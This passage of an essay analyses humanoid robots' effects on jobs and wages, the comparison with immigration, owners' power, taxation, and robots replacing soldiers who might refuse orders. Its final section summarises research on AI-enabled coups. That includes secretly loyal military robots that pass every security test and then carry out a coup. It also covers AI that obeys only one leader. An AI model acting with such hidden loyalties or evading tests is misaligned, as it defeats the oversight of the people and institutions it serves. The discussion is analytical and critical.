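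Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020), compared American local labour markets instead of industries and reached a similar figure of about three jobs lost per robot. Results from other countries are less gloomy. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), found that robots displaced German factory workers but that new service jobs offset the whole loss. The harm fell mostly on young people, who found fewer factory openings. In Japan, Daisuke Adachi, Daiji Kawaguchi and Yukiko Saito (2024) studied four decades of data and found that employment rose when robots became cheaper, perhaps because Japanese manufacturers could then sell much more.

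Robots displace workers from particular jobs, but whether a country ends up with fewer jobs depends on how its companies and customers respond. Harari's "definitely" is too strong for the robots studied so far, and Huang's promise of more jobs fits Japan much better than the United States.

The effect of immigration on pay is also disputed. Alessandro Caiumi and Giovanni Peri (2024) estimated that immigration between 2000 and 2019 raised the pay of less educated Americans by about 2 per cent, because immigrants often do work that complements theirs. If that is right, a robot can't have the same effect on these workers' pay as three immigrants, because robots and immigrants change it in opposite directions.

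Huang's shortage also fits the model. If 2,500 of the 100,000 workers in the example retired and nobody replaced them, pay would rise by about 2.5 per cent. A thousand robots could fill the gap without anyone losing a job. Customers would benefit, but the remaining workers would miss out on that rise, which is one reason employers and unions disagree about what a labour shortage is.

Huang has been more cautious about jobs on other occasions. "If the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss," he told CNN in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He did not expect that, because employment and productivity had risen together for 300 years. That record is reassuring about the total number of jobs, but less so for a 55-year-old welder who may retire before a better job arrives.

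### Changing the culture

People who fear that immigrants will change a culture usually underestimate how much the immigrants change. Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2020) studied the names that immigrants to the United States gave their children. After twenty years in the country, immigrant parents had closed about half the gap between their choices and those of native-born parents. The pace was about the same in recent decades as a century ago.

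At the Czech conference, the foreign minister, Petr Macinka, who spoke just before Harari, argued that a single newcomer adapts to the country, but when hundreds of thousands arrive in a short time, the country also has to adapt to them. Whether or not he is right about immigration, his argument fits AI quite well. One company can put the same assistant into millions of homes in a week, and the assistant won't gradually pick up local customs by living there, so its maker has to decide to change it.

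Some early evidence suggests that AI affects how people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of thousands of recorded talks and podcasts and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. This is a much smaller change than the changes to religion and romance that Harari predicts, but it happened quickly. Television and pop music have also changed cultures around the world, but most countries have kept their own languages and disputes.

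A humanoid robot that loads parts in a factory has little to do with this. One that looked after children could matter more, mainly because of what it said to them, and a tablet can say the same things.

### Divided loyalties

Immigrants have often been wrongly accused of disloyalty. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Forty years later, a federal commission reported finding no documented case of espionage or sabotage among them.

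A machine raises the question of who can give it orders after it is sold. Harari told his Czech audience that a British merchant who sold rifles to Afghans had no button to stop the rifles firing. The AI empires do have such buttons, he said, and the United States or China could press one to halt hospitals, transport and defence in countries that depend on their systems.

Something similar has already happened with farm machinery. In 2022 Russian soldiers took about $5 million worth of John Deere equipment from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and shipped some of it to Chechnya. CNN reported that they couldn't use it because somebody had locked it remotely. Few people outside Russia felt sorry for the soldiers, but any farmer who buys such a machine could be locked out the same way.

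Humanoid robots have network connections too. In September 2025 the security firm Alias Robotics reported that a Unitree G1 was sending data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its user. This shows that a robot can act for someone besides its owner, though many products send data to their makers and the finding doesn't prove that anyone planned to misuse it. Since Chinese companies now make nearly all humanoids, other countries have good reason to ask who controls the robots' software updates.

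On this point, Harari's accusation is fairer when made against robots than against immigrants. A government can inspect a robot's software, require that updates come from a local server, or refuse to buy the robot, all without wronging it. But a government cannot look inside an immigrant's head, and locking people up because of where their parents were born is unjust.

Harari also described a different kind of disloyalty at Davos. Vortigern, a king in fifth-century Britain, is said to have invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies, only for them to like the place and take it over. The mercenaries acted for themselves, and robots that did the same would be a case of rule by machines. A robot that obeys a company across the ocean when the company presses a button is a case of rule through machines. A country could suffer from either kind of disloyalty without the other.

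### Where the comparison breaks down

Immigrants keep their wages. They rent flats, buy food and get their hair cut, and other people have to build the flats, sell the food and cut the hair. The supply-shock model leaves this out, but it is easy to add. If newcomers' spending raises the demand for labour by g per cent, the formula for immigrants becomes:

wage change = (g − θ × ΔM / L × 100) / (s + d), in per cent

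If g is 1, adding a thousand immigrants to a market of 100,000 workers doesn't lower pay at all. A natural experiment suggests that this may happen. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, and enough of them settled in Miami to increase its workforce by about 7 per cent. With s + d at 1 and no extra demand, pay in the model would fall by 7 per cent. Card (1990) found almost no effect on the pay or employment of less skilled workers in Miami. Borjas (2017) re-examined the episode and found that pay fell by 10 to 30 per cent for men who had not finished high school. Other economists replied that his sample was too small and that its make-up had changed, and the disagreement continues.

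A robot has no wages to spend. After electricity and spare parts, the money it earns goes to its owner, who may live on another continent. It also pays no income tax or pension contributions. This weakens Huang's argument about ageing countries, which need people to fund pensions as well as do the work. A government can tax the owner instead, but it has to pass the tax and collect it from someone who can afford good lawyers to contest it.

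Robots also bring savings. An article in City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, points out that they won't need subsidised medical care or housing. Immigrants who are content with very little when young grow old and need public help like everyone else. The article also lists as an advantage that robots "won't go on strike for higher wages". Employers may well agree, but workers in the cannery town lost their influence because the line no longer stopped when they stopped work.

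Immigrants can also join a union, become citizens and vote, and their children are usually citizens from birth. In New York in 2025, the article says, an organisation of mostly immigrant taxi drivers was opposing the driverless taxi company Waymo, which wanted the state to stop requiring a safety driver at the wheel. Those drivers were once newcomers themselves. Driverless taxis can't vote, though the company that owns them can hire lobbyists.

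Finally, each immigrant has to learn the job, whereas a company may be able to copy a skill to all its robots, and a mistake just as quickly. It can also switch the robots off when business is slow. An employer with that power over people would own slaves, and a country that treats guest workers as labour to be sent home when the job is done has moved some way in that direction. Calling robots immigrants is therefore a little dangerous if it encourages people to think of immigrants as equipment.

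### Robots instead of immigrants

For years Japan's government had hopes for robots similar to Huang's, but it welcomed robots for being *unlike* immigrants, as the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson describes in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018). Its 2007 plan, *Innovation 25*, illustrated life in 2025 with an imaginary family, the Inobes, who had a household robot. Robertson argued that many officials and roboticists preferred such machines to foreign carers because robots would bring no foreign customs and no memories of Japan's wartime occupation of the carers' countries.

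In reality, Japan in 2025 had few household robots and many more foreigners. The number of foreign workers rose from about 486,000 in 2008 to 2.3 million by October 2024, and in 2019 the government created a new visa for sectors short of staff, including nursing care. James Wright spent months in a Japanese care home for *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) and found that robots had not replaced anybody because fetching, cleaning and supervising them took longer than doing the work by hand. Staff soon stopped using some of them. Karen Eggleston and colleagues (2021) found that nursing homes with robots employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts. These robots, which included lifting machines and monitoring systems, were far less capable than the best robots of 2026, but the government had been confident about them too.

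The American vice-president, JD Vance, made a different argument for machines in his *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025). He said that companies had become addicted to cheap labour, whether from foreign factories or through immigration, and that this had made them stop innovating. A venture capital firm had invited his audience. According to NOTUS's *JD Vance Tries to Bridge the Divide Between Tech and Populism*, he was trying to reconcile technology enthusiasts such as Musk with populists who distrust them. Replacing immigrants with machines could give both groups what they wanted.

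History supports part of this. At the end of 1964 the United States ended the bracero programme, which had brought in almost half a million Mexican farm workers a year on temporary contracts. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel (2018) found that farmers soon adopted machines, such as a tomato harvester that university engineers had already developed. So scarce labour sped up automation, as Vance would expect. But farmers replaced the Mexican workers with machines before they had to raise pay, and Clemens and colleagues found no sign that American farm workers got the higher wages the programme's opponents had promised.

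Bryan Caplan, in *Immigration, Innovation, and Half-Truths* (2025), accepts that cheap labour reduces the incentive to automate and argues that this is good. A labour shortage may prompt an invention, just as a broken window may prompt its owner to buy a better one, but the owner had other uses for the money. Engineers' time is limited too, and if people will happily pick tomatoes, Caplan would rather engineers worked on preventing death. His argument assumes that an invention is worth only what it saves on today's wages, but some inventions turn out to be useful for much more. A robotic hand that could pick tomatoes without crushing them might later help a paralysed person to eat.

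Lant Pritchett, a development economist formerly at the World Bank, had already made a broader case for migration in his article "People Over Robots" (2023). He argues that companies in rich countries develop driverless trucks and self-checkout machines because workers there are scarce, but the world has plenty of workers, many of whom would be glad to move. EconoFact's *Automation or (Immigrant) Labor?* (2023) summarises his complaint that rich countries use rare scientific talent to address a shortage they could solve by letting people in. According to Brookings' *People over robots*, he sees automation as a choice and argues that immigration limits distort the prices on which companies base it.

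The City Journal article responds that the people of Cincinnati care about more than wages. They might mind the crowding, the strain on public services or the change in their neighbourhood even if immigrants from Senegal left them no poorer, and the article argues that these concerns deserve some respect. They may, but a robot does nothing for the worker in Senegal, who would gain far more by moving than anyone in Cincinnati would lose. Pritchett also thinks refusing legal entry doesn't keep workers out when employers want them. He told Fortune that the way to secure the border is to give people and firms a legal way to meet.

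Pritchett's argument about efficiency depends on what robots cost. Suppose a migrant would take a warehouse job at $18 an hour. The half-speed humanoid with a technician for every four robots costs about $27 for an hour's worth of human work, so an employer would buy it only because the law keeps the migrant out. Pritchett is right that this is wasteful. But if the same robot worked at full speed with far less supervision, it would cost $5.50 an hour, and the employer would choose it even if the border were open. Migrants would then have to look for work that robots still did badly, such as caring for the old, and compete for it with former warehouse workers.

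## Would the owners of robots gain power over everyone else?

Workers who lose their jobs to robots also lose the power to halt work by striking. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers walked out at ports along the American East and Gulf coasts. They returned three days later after employers offered a raise of roughly 62 per cent over six years, and the following January they also won protections against automation. The employers gave way because ships were queueing offshore and nobody else could unload them. If they had had automatic cranes and a few dozen technicians to run them, they could have waited out the strike.

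The fear of losing leverage applies this to a whole society. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Employers need people's work, and governments need their taxes and cooperation.
2. People can withhold these things, so employers and governments have to offer something in return, such as wages, schools or a vote.
3. Machines that do the work make it cheaper to manage without people.
4. Employers and governments then have less reason to offer anything.
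5. People who have lost influence at work have less money and organisation with which to defend their influence over the government.

The replacements don't have to be as good as the people they replace. In 1981 President Reagan could dismiss more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers because supervisors and military staff kept enough planes flying.

The fourth step is the weakest. Being needed doesn't guarantee influence, since slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved and ruled them by force. People can also have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions because old people vote. Pensioners also benefit because younger voters expect to be old one day, an advantage displaced workers might lack. Still, a vote can protect people who no longer work, as long as officials keep counting votes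 and obeying the result.

### Just as rich, but weaker

Suppose robots triple a country's output, after inflation, while the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Total pay | 60 | 60 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 240 |
| Owners' income for each dollar of pay | $0.67 | $4 |

Workers as a group can buy exactly as much as before, though some may have lost their jobs while others got a pay rise. But the owners' income, which was two thirds of the workers', is now four times theirs.

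This matters whenever people compete for something that doesn't grow with the economy. The cannery town has one playing field and a fixed number of council seats. If each side spent all its income on a campaign over the field, the residents could once have outspent the company three to two. Now the company could outspend them four to one, even though nobody has taken any money from them.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this relative disempowerment and warn that rapid growth could hide it. They also describe absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford necessities because businesses run by AI outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment. If owners with 240 to spend start buying up farmland, for example, the unchanged pay of workers with 60 may buy less food.

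The example also depends on how fast output grows. Total pay stays the same because output triples while the labour share falls to a third of its old level. If output only doubled, pay would fall by a third. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 37 years to triple, so if the labour share fell to a third much sooner, workers would be poorer for a long time.

### How far this has gone

Nothing so drastic has happened yet. By the broad measure that Kulveit and colleagues use, the American labour share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. A narrower official measure, for non-farm businesses, fell to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. Richard Freeman's *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014) reports that the labour share also fell in 26 of 30 rich countries between 1990 and 2009. Humanoid robots can't have caused these declines, and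 economists also blame trade and weaker unions.

Many workers are also owners, because their pensions are invested in shares, but ownership is very unequal. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of households held close to 90 per cent of all household-owned shares in 2025.

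Ordinary savers also can't buy shares in many of the companies most likely to profit. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today, according to Trammell and Patel. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Tesla, but Figure and 1X are private.

None of this shows who will earn money from humanoid robots, because so few of them have gone to factories and warehouses.

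### Owning your replacement

Freeman, who measured the effect of robots on American wages with Borjas, asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn their salary. If they own the robot, they keep the money and have their days free. If somebody else owns it, the owner collects their old salary and they have to look for worse-paid work. The robot does the job equally well in both cases. Freeman concludes that ownership matters more than how capable the machines are, and that workers without a stake in them will become "serfs".

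In the tripled economy, workers who started with no capital would have to own half of the capital to get back to 60 per cent of national income, with 60 in pay and 120 from their shares. A government could give them the same 120 by taxing the owners, but Freeman doubts that governments will, and he thinks unions have become too weak to win it through bargaining.

Owning shares and receiving a payment also differ in the bargaining power they give people. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that people who live on redistributed income would be in "a weak bargaining position" if those in control decided to stop paying. Alaska is a mild example. Since 1982, the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. But Alaskans still receive the dividend every year,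 because politicians who want to abolish it have to stand for election.

Freeman's favourite remedy is for employees to own part of the company they work for. This gives them a reason to work harder, but if the company goes bankrupt, they lose their jobs and savings together. Freeman (2018), in *Ownership when AI robots do more of the work*, accepts that employee ownership won't be enough, and also proposes pension funds, mutual funds and national investment funds. All of these are easier to build up while people still have wages to save.

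A fund can pay people an income without giving them much control. Norway's national fund owned about 1 per cent of Tesla in 2025 and voted against Musk's pay package, which passed with more than 75 per cent of the vote. Many funds voting together can restrain a founder, and Musk was complaining about this when he attacked the firms that advise them. But savers rarely have any say in how their funds vote.

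### Machines that imitate and machines that assist

Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks the design of the machines matters too. Machines that imitate people compete with them for work, while machines that help people do what nobody could do before make those people more valuable, as a bulldozer does for its driver. He calculates that an hour of work in America now earns more than ten times what it did in 1820, largely thanks to machines that extended what people could do. His "Turing Trap" is a society that has built too many machines that imitate people, leaving those who have lost power with no way to get it back.

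Part of a worker's power comes from knowledge that an employer cannot own. A skilled welder can take what she knows to a competitor. But if she spends a month training a robot by steering it through her job, her employer gets a recording of her skill that it can keep, copy and sell, and it no longer needs her to weld.

Companies are tempted to use machines that imitate people because a machine like that can replace a worker without any reorganisation. A humanoid robot is about as close as a machine can get to a direct replacement. Brynjolfsson thinks companies often miss something better. If Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had endless free pottery but no modern medicine.

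The distinction between assisting workers and replacing them is hard to apply because the same machine can do both. A bulldozer helps its driver and replaces workers who dug with shovels. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and airlines hired more pilots only because people then wanted to fly much more. Twenty humanoids can assist the technician who looks after them while replacing other workers. Engineers who want to protect workers' bargaining power therefore can't tell from the machine alone whether they have succeeded.

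### States that live on oil

Governments that earn most of their money from oil don't need much from their citizens. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect the same of governments that live on taxes from AI companies. Such a government would have less reason to pay for schools, because educated citizens would no longer bring in more tax. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil, because it doesn't run out and could replace officials as well as workers.

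But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who report that child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats to the rulers, because an autocrat who fears a revolt has a reason to win support by building hospitals.

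Norway did even better. It gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil, and had saved over $300,000 per citizen when Drago and Laine were writing. It remains one of the best-governed countries in the world, even though Drago and Laine suggest that a government budget like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's would be a sign that the curse had arrived. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil, so its example is encouraging for countries that are well governed now, but much less so for others.

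The economist Paul Krugman calls the idea that natural resources hold countries back "familiar though controversial". Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) examined two centuries of data and found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Drago and Laine also underrate a difference between AI and oil. The owner of an oilfield can pump from it for decades, while an AI company that stops spending on new models soon loses its customers to a competitor that keeps spending.

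### Rich owners who decide very little

In most versions of the argument, the owners of the robots gain power, but Kulveit and colleagues think that even the owners could lose control, without any plot by the machines. Suppose a cannery owner lets an AI system set prices and choose suppliers. His competitors do the same, and soon anyone who checks an AI's decisions loses business to someone who doesn't. The owner is richer than ever, but he approves decisions he no longer understands.

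They expect some of the damage to come early. A company that thinks robots will be welding in five years has little reason to train welders today, and a teenager has little reason to learn. The shortage of welders then makes the robots more necessary.

They also argue that using the government to solve the economic problem makes people more dependent on it. Citizens who once paid for the state would instead need money from it. This is a good reason to worry about relying on government payments alone, but a weak argument against making them, because people with neither wages nor payments would depend on charity.

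An owner can keep power over a system without following every decision it makes. Shareholders leave decisions to managers and keep control as long as they can dismiss those managers. The cannery owner would lose control only if switching the system off would ruin him, which is close to what Samuel Butler feared in 1863.

### Would people live off their robots?

Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, both economists at George Mason University, agree that pay could collapse but disagree about how bad that sounds. In a 2011 post on the economics site Econlib, Caplan summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon thought people would keep getting richer, while Thomas Malthus expected growing populations to keep most people close to starvation. In Caplan's version, robots multiply until they earn only enough to keep themselves running. People can't earn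 more than robots for the same work, but they live very well on the land, capital and robots they own.

But many people own none of these things. Khoth, a commenter on the post, pointed out that a robot could probably run on less than a person needs to live. If a fast humanoid costs $5.50 an hour, as in the earlier example, nobody can charge more than that for the same work, and further improvements would lower that price. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* rewrote the slogan as plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, and noted that Karl Marx had predicted this.

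The two economists returned to the subject in 2016, when Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by computer copies of human minds. He wrote that robots would dominate the world and end people's ability to earn wages. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that robots would dominate people no more than ordinary workers "dominate" shareholders. In another Econlib post, he added that nobody feels sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders for not building the cars themselves. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that most of Caplan's objections were about his choice of words. They debated the question in New York that October, and The Soho Forum (2023) later published the recording.

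General Motors is an awkward example for Caplan because its shareholders lost everything when it went bankrupt in 2009, and the American government and a union health fund took most of the new company. Shares depend on courts and governments to enforce them, and can become worthless if the business fails or the rules change. Hanson was more careful, writing only that people could own most of the new economy "for a while". Caplan does allow for one disaster, predicting in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that copied minds that really thought like people would probably do terrible things to the first people they met.

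### Could competition or human skill protect workers?

Competition among owners usually benefits everyone else. If three canneries use robots, they will cut prices to win customers. The World Economic Forum article *Automation and the questions we should be asking*, by a Nobel laureate, argues that competition to invest would help workers too. New robots would lower wages and raise profits at first. The profits would then attract investment in other equipment, which would make workers more productive and bring wages back up.

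This works if the number of robots stops growing. If the new investment buys more robots, wages may never catch up. Cheaper tins of fish also don't restore the workers' leverage, because a strike wouldn't stop any of the three canneries. Employers raise pay today because they are competing for workers.

Trammell and Patel explain how much depends on whether machines can replace people. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so piling up hammers makes each hammer less valuable and each hand more valuable. They think this is why the rich haven't ended up with everything already. A robot brings its own hands. Economists describe the difference with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), which measures how readily companies switch between machines and people when their relative cost changes. In the standard model:

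owners' income / total pay = c × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

K is the amount of capital, L is the number of workers, and c is a constant. The table shows what happens when capital per worker doubles in an economy where owners start with 40 per cent of income.

| σ | Owners' share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace people) | 25% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 (easy to replace people) | 49% |

Most studies of the past find a σ below 1, which means that as owners saved more, their share of income fell. Trammell and Patel expect advanced robots to push σ well above 1. If σ were 2, owners would reach the 80 per cent share in the earlier example once capital per worker had grown 36-fold. If nothing else changed, output would then be nine times as large and wages three times as high. Workers would be far richer than in the first example but would have fallen just as far behind the owners.

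Trammell and Patel predict that with full automation the owners' share will approach 100 per cent. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, thinks this is very unlikely because it would require either that there is no task at which people are relatively better, or that capital keeps growing forever. Fast progress works against endless growth because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If machines lose 30 per cent of their value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, every new machine has to earn 33 per cent a year, however many there already are. But Albrecht accepts that the owners' share could reach 70 or 80 per cent, which is enough for workers to lose most of their leverage.

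Some human work might also keep its market value. A string quartet still needs four players, and if people want human musicians, nurses and teachers, they may spend a growing share of their income on them as everything else gets cheaper. Trammell and Patel agree that labour's share of income could even rise if people remained essential to enough things. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that even if parents want human teachers, nobody will have a reason to fund the schools. That goes too far, since rich parents already pay for human teachers and would presumably continue.

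However, workers can be well paid and still have little leverage. A private tutor who goes on strike inconveniences one family, while the dockworkers closed ports that handle about half the country's container trade.

### Could voters tax the owners?

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should be easier in an automated economy, as long as democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard. They recommend a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth, along with heavier taxes on large inheritances. The capital tax has to be worldwide because a robot factory that needs no local workers can go anywhere. An investor with equal amounts in two countries could shift the balance to two to one by putting all new investment in the country with lower taxes. This would take about a decade at a 5 per cent return, but a year at 100 per cent.

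Albrecht objects that even a worldwide tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on earning 5 per cent after a 50 per cent tax, machines have to earn 10 per cent before it. Companies then buy fewer machines, so the remaining workers produce less and earn less.

In a simple version of his model, owners and workers each receive 50 out of an output of 100, and σ is 1. In the long run, a 50 per cent tax on capital income cuts capital to a quarter of its original level and output to 50. Workers earn 25 and receive the 12.5 that the tax raises, which gives them 37.5. Owners keep 12.5. Workers are therefore a quarter poorer, as Albrecht would predict, but they now have three times the owners' income instead of the same amount. Someone who cares only about living standards should reject this tax, but someone who fears being ruled by the owners might accept the lower income. Real savers probably respond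 less strongly to taxes than this, which would make the tax less costly.

Taxes on land avoid the problem, because nobody can move land abroad or make less of it. But Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources together earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, so taxing them can't close a gap as large as the one in the first example.

Any of these taxes requires a government that still answers to voters. Trammell and Patel think governments can remain accountable in this way, because people may have power through the damage they could do even when nobody needs their work. They suggest that people whose work no longer gives them power could find another way to keep it, just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym. The comparison is hopeful, but they don't describe this other way in much detail, and a society in which people are heard because they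 could release a virus would be dangerous. A tax on the owners also needs somebody to collect it if they refuse to pay, which is currently the job of bailiffs and police officers, most of whom live on wages themselves.

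## Could robots replace the soldiers and police a ruler depends on?

Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order. A ruler who wants to clear a square of protesters needs a minister or general to pass the order down through officers to several thousand of them. Most usually obey because they are paid, frightened or convinced, but some may refuse if the order is shocking enough, and the ruler can't know in advance how many. If robots did the work, the ruler would have to convince only the people who control them.

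### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany, to demand reform. The authorities had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers feared a massacre. Some of the militiamen refused to turn out. Local party leaders telephoned Berlin, got no clear instructions in time and let the march pass. Nobody seems to have ordered the men to shoot, so the refusal came partly from officials who did not want to give that order and probably doubted that everyone would follow it.

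In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, was in the parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters planned a night assault led by Alpha, a KGB commando unit. Alpha's officers refused to take part, several army commanders held back, and the coup collapsed. Seven months earlier, Alpha had obeyed orders to help storm the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania. Fourteen civilians died, and Soviet leaders denied responsibility. The commandos seem to have been unwilling to take the blame again, so they may have refused as much to protect themselves as out of conscience.

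Soldiers who refuse orders don't always stop a crackdown. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The government arrested him, found other commanders and sent the army in anyway. The troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. They estimated that a non-violent campaign was 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. If that figure is a ratio of odds, which this kind of statistical model normally produces, defections would raise a 10 per cent chance of success to about 84 per cent. It can't be a ratio of probabilities, because that would raise the same chance to 460 per cent. The estimate may still exaggerate the effect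 of defections, since soldiers are more willing to desert a ruler who is already losing.

### From Wiener to "AI-Enabled Coups"

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1948 a French friar, Dominique Dubarle, reviewed his work in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that could govern people by predicting what they would do. Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that such machines were "helpless by themselves" and would not take power on their own. The real danger, he thought, was that a person or a group would use them to control everyone else. In 1947 *The Atlantic* had published his letter refusing to give an engineer a copy of his wartime research because it would help people build guided missiles, which others went on to build without him.

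*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, mainly examined whether weapons that choose their own targets could obey the laws of war. It also warned that robots without emotions would let dictators attack their own people "without fear their troops would turn on them".

Emotions also make soldiers panic, take revenge and burn villages. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that robots might therefore commit fewer war crimes. He and Human Rights Watch could both be right. An army that never looted and never refused an order might make people safer under a decent government, but would remove one of their last protections under a bad one.

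Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could help a very small group, or even one person, seize power:

1. **Open loyalty to one leader.** A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, so he no longer needs human supporters.
2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company builds systems that secretly serve him. They could include military robots that pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army has deployed them.
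3. **Exclusive access.** A few people have sole use of AI that is better than any human at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and they use it to gain power until they can take the rest.

The governor who refused to leave office after losing an election relied on police robots that were openly loyal to him. Everyone in his province could see this and could have objected when he bought them. Secret loyalty is more alarming because it could work in a country whose government had done nothing wrong. Exclusive access might not require any robots.

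These routes all depend on AI that can do most of the work of an army or a government in place of people. Plotters with a mediocre system would still need many human helpers, any of whom might reveal the plot. With an extremely capable system, they would have to trust the AI with the coup after removing the people who might have kept it in check.

### Twenty commanders

Suppose a ruler needs several commanders to carry out an order. Each refuses with probability p, and they decide separately. If there are n of them:

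chance that all comply = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an order goes through only if all twenty commanders obey, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. Each one will probably obey, but the chance that they all do is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If robots that always obey replace fifteen of the commanders, only five people can refuse, and the chance that the order goes through rises to 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent.

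But a ruler rarely needs everyone, and the Chinese government went ahead in Beijing without General Xu. If any fifteen of the twenty units are enough to clear the square, twenty commanders deciding independently will stop the ruler only about 1 per cent of the time. If fifteen of the units were robots, he could clear the square even if all five human commanders refused.

Commanders don't decide separately either. They telephone each other, and each refusal makes it less dangerous for the next commander to refuse. Suppose that four orders in five seem ordinary and everybody obeys them, while the fifth is so shocking that each commander refuses with probability 0.5. The average refusal rate is still 0.1, but the results are very different because all the refusals fall on the shocking orders.

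| Who carries out the order | Chance of success if the ruler needs all twenty units | Chance if he needs any fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty people who decide separately | 12% | 99% |
| Twenty people who react to the same shocking order | 80% | 80% |
| Five people who decide separately and fifteen obedient robot units | 59% | 100% |
| Twenty robot units under one control that fails 10% of the time | 90% | 90% |

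The probabilities are invented, but the second row is closest to what a country should want from its army. The commanders carry out all the ordinary orders and stop nearly all the shocking ones, even if the ruler can manage without five of the commanders. Twenty robot units under a single control system also succeed or fail together, but a failure caused by a crashed server or a hacked network is as likely to stop a flood rescue as a massacre.

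Single control also means that anyone who takes over the robots' software gets all twenty units, while a colonel who changes sides brings only his own. A brave technician, a foreign spy agency or the ruler's own deputy could take over the software.

### Robots built for war

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, makes a humanoid robot called Phantom for factories and armies. Early in 2026 it sent two to Ukraine. According to The Next Web, the American government backed the tests, which focused on moving supplies in dangerous areas. Its article *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son wants* adds that the robots did some reconnaissance and that no humanoid has yet fired a weapon in a conflict.

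Foundation has about $24 million in Pentagon contracts. Thubron explains in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield* that the money pays for research into inspection, logistics and weapons handling, not for a fleet of robots. He reports that the robots in Ukraine could carry only about 20 kg, were not waterproof and had too little battery life for wide use. Eric Trump, the president's son, is the company's chief strategy adviser, an arrangement that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called corruption.

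The company's next model should run for about six hours, get up after a fall and have wrists better suited to firing weapons, according to a BBC report carried by Hiru News. Chief executive Sankaet Pathak wants to build at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 and eventually make them for less than $20,000 each. As of September 2026, the company had rolled out about ten, according to *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026).

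Several leading robotics companies promised in 2022 not to weaponise their robots. In *Robot soldiers are being built in America to fight tomorrow's wars*, Marcus reports that Pathak said he would build armed ones "tomorrow" if the American military asked. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) puts the possible date as early as 2027. Pathak's best argument is that an army that can send robots into a building to find one person doesn't have to bomb everyone inside. If the robots work, this could save many lives in a war, but it would also help a government find one person in a block of flats.

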